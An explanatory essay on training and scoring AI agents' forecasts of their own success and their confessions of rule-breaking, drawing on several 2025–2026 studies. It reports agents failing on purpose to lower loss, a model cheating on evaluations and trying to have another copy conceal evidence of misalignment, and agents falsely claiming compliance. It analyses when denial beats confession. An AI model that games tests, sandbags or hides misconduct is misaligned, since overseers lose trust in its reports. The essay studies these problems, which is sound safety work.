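A submitted patch shows only that the agent's credence in it is above some threshold. To learn more, a developer can ask the agent how likely the patch is to work, or what it did to make the tests pass. The developer then scores the answers for honesty and uses the ordinary task reward for the work. A forecast of success is a probability for one event, so any proper scoring rule applies once someone has decided whether the run succeeded. A report of past conduct has to be compared with a record, and the agent often knows more about what it did than the person or system checking the report.

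### Confidence in a step and confidence in the task

An agent may take dozens of actions in one run, or trajectory, and its confidence can refer to the next step or to the whole task. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration separately for each. Step-level calibration means that of the steps the agent gives a 90% chance of achieving their local goal, such as opening the right file, 90% do. Trajectory-level calibration means that at every checkpoint, such as after the tenth step, 90% of the runs the agent then rates at 90% end in success. Because each checkpoint is assessed separately, overconfidence late in a run can't cancel out underconfidence early on.

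The first kind of calibration does not yield the second. Suppose a task has two steps, each of which succeeds half the time, and the agent always states 50%. Its step confidences are perfectly calibrated, and their product is 25%. But if one coin toss decides both steps, the task succeeds 50% of the time when heads is good for both, and never when heads is good for the first step and bad for the second. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ, the chance that both succeed is

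p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two steps that each succeed 90% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, both succeed 85.5% of the time, compared with 81% if they were independent. Lin and colleagues measured this dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. It was positive for both models they tested, and multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated the chance that all the steps would succeed at every length beyond a few steps.

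Retrying makes the product of step confidences even less useful. The survey's formulas assume that no later step can repair a failed one, and Lin and colleagues say the formulas don't cover agents that retry or replan. Suppose a task needs one command to work, and the agent can try three times with an independent 60% chance each time. It will succeed 93.6% of the time. If it fails twice and then succeeds, the 60% confidence for each attempt is well calibrated, but the product is 21.6% even though the agent completed the task. The product can also be too high, because an agent can carry out every step correctly and still fix the wrong bug.

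A step could instead count as successful if the task can still be completed after it. The task then succeeds exactly when all its steps do, but nobody can observe during the run whether a step succeeded in this sense, and estimating that is the problem the developer started with. It is simpler to ask the agent for the probability that the whole task will succeed and score that probability against the final outcome.

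### A forecaster outside the agent

A separate model can make the forecast instead of the agent. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) fitted one to records of finished runs. They summarized the token probabilities from each run in 48 numbers, including measures of how the agent's certainty changed between steps and how certain it was at the end. A logistic regression, trained with a proper loss, turned these numbers into a probability of success. Since the agent is not trained on the forecast, it has no incentive to change its work to suit the forecast.

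The table compares the agent's stated confidence with the version of this calibrator that keeps only the most useful of the 48 numbers. Ranking accuracy is the chance that a successful run gets a higher confidence than a failed one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Questions | Calibration error: stated | Calibration error: calibrator | Brier loss: stated | Brier loss: calibrator | Ranking accuracy: stated | Ranking accuracy: calibrator |
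|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.196 | 0.140 | 65.5% | 75.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.523 | 0.213 | 59.3% | 70.6% |
| HLE (very hard exam questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.531 | 0.090 | 61.4% | 64.4% |

On the hardest questions, the calibrator is barely better at telling good runs from bad ones. Most of its improvement there probably comes from learning that the agent usually fails.

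That lesson doesn't transfer to tasks with a different failure rate. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA had an error of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly better than one trained on HotpotQA itself, but 0.304 on GPQA. One trained on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, had an error of 0.504 on HLE. The researchers then trained a general calibrator on seven datasets and tested it on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. Its calibration error was lower than that of a calibrator trained on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), and they present this as the best result. But it did worse on the Brier loss (0.245 against 0.233), which is a proper score, unlike calibration error. Always saying 50% would have given a Brier loss of 0.25.

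Another language model assigned the success labels, and it agreed with human experts 90 to 95% of the time on a sample. As with separate claims, the calibrator therefore forecasts the checker's verdict.

### Training the agent to forecast its own result

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained the agent itself to forecast its success. At every step, Qwen2.5-7B chose an action and stated the probability, from 0 to 100, that the run would succeed. The reward for each forecast was 1 minus its Brier loss, scored against the final result of the run. The training algorithm already made several attempts at each task to compare them, so scoring the forecasts needed no extra runs.

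In the first experiments, the model trained on runs recorded before its training began. Its ranking accuracy over all steps rose from 52% to 68% on ALFWorld, from 58% to 72% on TextWorld, a text adventure game, and from 46% to 85% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. These figures overstate the model's skill, because failed runs tend to go on longer. A predictor given only the step number and output length reached 79%, 86% and 80%.

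Hathidara then trained agents on their own live attempts at ALFWorld tasks, six per task. All four rewards that scored confidence included an extra term. The spread term favours forecasts near 50%, and the dispersion term favours forecasts that differ from the group's average. The balanced versions give successes and failures equal weight within each group of attempts. A control model earned a bonus only for stating its confidence in the right format.

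| Reward for the forecast | Task success | Calibration error | Brier loss | Ranking accuracy, first three steps | Success among the most confident 10% of early steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.1% | 0.419 | 0.250 | 68.9% | 49.3% |
| Format only | 18.8% | 0.429 | 0.253 | 70.8% | 46.5% |
| Brier with spread | 19.4% | 0.115 | 0.052 | 76.1% | 56.1% |
| Balanced Brier | 19.7% | 0.114 | 0.054 | 76.5% | 60.9% |
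| Brier with dispersion | 18.9% | 0.054 | 0.044 | 79.0% | 63.5% |
| Balanced with dispersion | 20.3% | 0.053 | 0.047 | 73.7% | 65.7% |

Much of the improvement in calibration comes from the agent learning how often it fails, as Hathidara acknowledges. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs, so an agent that always predicted 5.7% would have a calibration error near zero and a Brier loss of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier losses were between 0.044 and 0.054. The two right-hand columns are better evidence that the forecasts became informative, although each reward was used in only one training run.

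The spread term makes the reward improper. With the weight used here, an agent with credence p maximizes its expected reward by stating (p + 0.2)/1.4, so an agent certain that it will fail does best by stating 14%. On these steps, the reward-maximizing forecast is too high by about 0.13 on average. The measured calibration error was 0.115, so the spread term may account for most of it.

The agents mainly learned which tasks they would fail. Their ranking accuracy rose from 56% to between 64% and 70%, even when measured before they saw the result of any action. But on ALFWorld they became no better at telling a successful attempt from a failed attempt at the same task, and no reward met the criterion Hathidara set in advance for this. On TextWorld, the one reward tested live did bring some improvement in the first three steps.

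Six ways of scoring the forecasts, including absolute error, which is improper, gave similar ranking accuracy on recorded WebShop runs, between 82% and 88%. Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the forecasts, so an agent that exaggerates every credence can still put its runs in the right order. The similar results therefore don't show that properness is unimportant.

A supervisor can use such forecasts to decide which runs to watch, but when to step in also depends on how easily a mistake can be undone. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which an agent can easily undo, with sending an email to the wrong person. Two runs may be equally likely to fail even though only one needs to be stopped now.

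### Failing on purpose

An agent that forecasts its own success can also lower its loss by failing on purpose. A model that Damani and colleagues trained only on the Brier loss did this by giving wrong answers. If an agent has a 70% chance of success, trying and forecasting 70% gives an expected loss of 0.21, while failing on purpose and forecasting 0% gives a loss of zero.

RLCR removes this gain for a single forecast by adding one point for success. Whether this still works over several steps depends on how the developer combines the rewards.

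Suppose the agent makes T forecasts during a run, its chance of success stays at p throughout, and the developer adds up the losses but counts success once. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of

p − Tp(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above 1 − 1/T. With ten forecasts, the agent should fail on purpose unless it has more than a 90% chance of success. With 50 forecasts, the threshold is 98%.

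Turning the loss into a positive reward creates a different problem, because an agent can then earn more by failing slowly than by succeeding quickly. If each forecast earns 1 minus its Brier loss and the developer adds these up, an agent that deliberately fails can take 50 useless steps, forecast a 0% chance of success at each one and collect 50 points. An agent that finishes the task in ten steps earns at most 11.

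Averaging the losses over the run solves both problems. If the chance of success, p, doesn't change during the run, an honest attempt earns p², as under RLCR, and extra steps earn no extra points. But the agent may still prefer a worse plan whose result it learns sooner. Suppose plan A has a 60% chance of success and its first action reveals whether it will work, while plan B has a 70% chance and stays uncertain to the end. With ten forecasts, plan A has a loss of 0.24 on the first and nothing on the other nine, so it earns 0.6 − 0.024 = 0.576. Plan B earns 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49.

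A larger bonus for success reduces the agent's incentive to sacrifice success for a more predictable outcome, but doesn't eliminate it. An honest forecast has an expected Brier loss of at most 0.25, so with a bonus of λ points the agent lowers its probability of success by at most 0.25/λ. With a bonus of 10, that is at most 2.5 percentage points.

Hathidara's live training avoids the problem in another way. It credits each action with the final success and with the score of the forecast made at that same step, but not with the scores of later forecasts. Choosing plan A then earns 0.36 and choosing plan B earns 0.49, so training favors plan B, the better plan. This protection comes from the update rule, and many reinforcement-learning algorithms instead credit an action with all the rewards that follow it, which would bring back the preference for plan A.

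Task success stayed between 18.9% and 20.3% under the four rewards, so there is no sign that agents failed on purpose. The experiment wasn't a test of the danger, though, because no live agent trained on the confidence reward without the success term. Agents that trained on recorded runs had no opportunity to fail deliberately, since the outcomes were already fixed. (An agent whose low forecast leads a supervisor to halt the run also affects its own label, like an adviser whose advice changes the outcome.)

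### What counts as success

All these rewards assume that someone can tell whether the run succeeded. In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the answer there depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time.

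| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, partly because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks.

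The honest forecast also depends on how the evaluator counts exploits. Suppose an agent expects to solve a task properly 50% of the time, pass by exploiting a bug 30% of the time and fail the other 20%. Its honest forecast of success is 50% if exploits count as failures, 80% if they count as successes and 71% if the evaluator discards them. If exploits count as failures and the agent forecasts 80%, its expected Brier loss is 0.34 instead of 0.25, although it may have judged its abilities correctly and misunderstood only what counts as success.

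A developer can avoid part of this confusion by asking for two probabilities, one that the work will pass and one that it will pass within the rules. Scoring the second still requires a definition of the rules and someone who can detect violations. Cheating that the evaluator misses counts as a success under all three treatments.

### Reports of what the agent did

The second of these probabilities concerns the agent's conduct, which the agent can simply report once the run is over. Agents that haven't been trained to do this often report poorly. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined what agents wrote after breaking a rule in realistic office tasks, and it lists 172 judged violations for ten of the models. In 60 cases the agent falsely reported that it had complied, in 48 it described the action without calling it a violation, in 62 it disclosed the violation, usually with a justification, and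 in two it left the violation out of the report. The models differed widely. Gemma 4 26B claimed compliance after 12 of 20 violations, and Qwen 3.8 27B after none of 10.

A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. An agent that has cheated can truthfully say "all tests pass" and still deceive the user by leaving out the cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. The agent clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of the 264 episodes in which it cheated (27%). A model's willingness to take shortcuts, as stated beforehand, was only weakly related to how often it cheated.

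A rule that scores only the claims in the report would reward an agent for accurately reporting "all tests pass", even if it left out that it had broken an instruction. The developer has to ask the agent directly whether it broke any instruction, and reward it for answering correctly.

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI scored a model's account of its own work in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After the model answers, a second prompt asks it for a confession, a structured report in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainty. Training rewards the confession only for its honesty, and this reward does not affect the reward for the original answer.

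Separating the task reward from the confession reward avoids two bad incentives. If a confession lowered the task reward, a model that had cheated would do better to deny it. If the confession reward also trained the original answer, the model could gain by breaking rules blatantly, since a blatant violation is easier to report accurately than a doubtful one. With separate rewards, the behaviour is held fixed before scoring starts. *Rewarding Doubt* does the same with answers.

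OpenAI's reward is not itself a proper scoring rule. During training, a language model rates the confession's accuracy, and that rating is the label. For the evaluations, the researchers used tasks that tend to provoke a particular kind of misconduct, and asked a different judge whether the confession admitted to it. GPT-5 Thinking, the model they trained, already confessed fairly well, and training improved its confessions somewhat.

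It is less clear whether the training made the model more honest. The researchers found no confession, before or after training, that was wrong because the model had deliberately left something out. The errors came from confusion or ambiguous instructions, so the model may have learned to check its work more thoroughly. In the terms used for forecasts, that would narrow an information gap rather than a reporting gap.

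In a harder test of the method, the model had to write lines with a set number of words, and a weak judge graded them. During training, the model learned to fool the judge more often, but the share of wrong answers it confessed to rose to 100%. The researchers didn't run the same training without confessions, so the rise may have other causes.

### When the judge cannot check

A confession often helps the judge, because it says where to look. Suppose a model has broken a rule. Let d be the chance that the judge discovers this if the model denies it, and d′ the chance that the judge confirms it if the model confesses. If the model earns a point whenever the judge agrees with its report, confessing earns d′ on average and denying earns 1 − d. The model should therefore confess only if

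d + d′ > 1.

| Chance the judge finds a denied violation | Chance the judge confirms a confessed one | Expected reward for confessing | Expected reward for denying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

A judge that misses most violations can still reward honesty if it can verify confessions. Denial scores better when the evidence is gone or the violation was an intention that left no trace. The agent may also influence the chances of detection and verification. According to METR, the incidents that OpenAI reported with GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. Each trace that an agent removes lowers d and makes denial more attractive.

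The judge has to confirm true confessions much more often than false ones, which requires evidence other than the confession. A judge that believed every confession would set d′ to 1, but it would also give a point to a model that confessed to something it hadn't done. Confessing would then be the safest report for every model, guilty or not, so the report would carry no information.

Researchers can avoid the need for a judge by creating the misconduct themselves. *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) trained a model on short conversations in which it answers a factual question and then says whether its answer was true. Each of the 385 questions appeared once with a correct first answer and once with a false one, so the right reply to the follow-up was known in advance. The training was supervised fine-tuning on example replies, without a separate reward. The researchers then questioned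 models with hidden objectives and detected those objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Models without the training lied under the same questioning and scored 0.

In a follow-up project, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that the trained model made more factual mistakes on questions similar to those in the training data, presumably because half of the example answers were false.

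The labels in this training are reliable only because the researchers planted the falsehoods. When an agent breaks a rule during real work and nobody can find out, there is no label to score its report against. The developer can only hope that the habit of admitting planted errors carries over to such cases. The tests with hidden objectives are evidence that it sometimes does.
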